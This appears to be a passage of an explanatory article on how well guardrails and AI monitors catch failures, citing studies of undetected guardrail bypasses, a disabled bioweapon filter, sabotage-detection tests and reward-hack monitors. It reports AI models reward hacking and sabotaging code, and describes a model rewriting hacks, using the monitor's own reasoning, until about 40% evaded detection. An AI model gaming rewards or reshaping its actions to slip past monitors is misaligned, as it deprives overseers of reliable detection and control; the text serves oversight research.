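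In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether logs reveal that a guardrail has stopped working. They injected ten kinds of fault into five multi-agent systems and asked language models to identify each fault from the run's log. In 25 of the runs, the guardrail passed a request it should have blocked. Each model listed the bypass among its top three guesses in at most one of those runs. Giving the models a fault-free log for comparison didn't help, because a forged approval looks like a real one.

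A tester can immediately detect a guardrail that has stopped blocking by sending a request it must block, provided the request takes the same route as real traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages. A laboratory test would not have exposed this, because nothing was wrong with the filter itself. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) reproduced a similar fault in a layered filter by breaking the rule that acts on its verdicts. Checking the model's accuracy couldn't detect the fault, since the model hadn't changed.

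### What developers have published

No AI developer appears to have published a test that measures how often an agent fails and how often its monitor misses those failures, using the same runs at several levels of a stressor. OpenAI's monitorability evaluations come close. OpenAI treats monitorability as a property of both systems, because the agent's reasoning has to contain the relevant information and the monitor has to understand it. But its published results for GPT-5.4 don't appear to compare different lengths or loads.

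Other published results come from tests with planted faults. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's latest monitor for coding agents got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, though the company acknowledged that the test is easier than real deployment in several ways.

In a 2026 risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic describes a test of a monitor that watches models during training. The monitor detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks, which are ways to score well on a task without doing it properly. It missed one hack because the instructions in the transcript described it as permissible.

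Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor reliably caught. After a single rewrite, the monitor still flagged every hack often enough for it to count as a severe problem. When the model could read the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 attempts, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. The detection rate for planted faults therefore depends heavily on how much effort went into hiding them. An agent's accidental mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than either set of rewritten hacks.
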